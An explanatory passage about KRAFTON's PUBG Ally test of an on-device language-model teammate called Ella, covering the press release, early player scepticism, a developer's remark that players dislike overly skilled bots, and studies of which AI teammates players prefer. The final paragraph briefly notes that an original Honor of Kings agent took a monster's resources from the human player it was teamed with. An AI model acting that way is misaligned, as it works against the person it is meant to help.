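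KRAFTON opened PUBG Ally to players worldwide from 17 June to 1 July 2026. In a special mode of PUBG: Battlegrounds, each player teamed up with an AI character called Ella and could speak to her in Chinese, English or Korean. According to KRAFTON's press release, published by the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 as *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026), a small language model runs on the player's own machine and uses NVIDIA's ACE technology for game characters. The company claims that Ella responds with very little delay when she has to move or collect equipment, and that she takes the conversation and the state of the match into account when planning. The press release doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and in an interview with NVIDIA, KRAFTON's developers describe distillation from a larger language model instead.

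The first reactions were sceptical. On the day the test began, Allan (2026) reported in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'* that many players doubted the idea or expected it to be funny. Allan wasn't impressed either. These were reactions to the announcement, so they don't show how often Ella obeyed, how long she took to answer or whether she helped anyone win. The best-known success story, in which Ally remembered a tester's favourite rifle, comes from KRAFTON's own developers.

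Two weeks after the test ended, Seong Jun-sik, who heads KRAFTON's research on AI for games, told journalists that players dislike AI bots that are too good. 곽 reported in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* (2026) that KRAFTON aims to make a character that resembles a person, and is developing versions of Ally that range from a simple stand-in for a missing player to a partner with human-level skill.

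The studies support this only in part. Players of Coins did prefer agents that seemed less competent, but in Hanabi some of the best-liked agents were also among the strongest when playing with copies of themselves. In Honor of Kings, players rated the original agent's behaviour as less reasonable than the helpful agent's, although both had the same training in how to win. A weaker version of the original agent might still have taken the monster's resources from the player.
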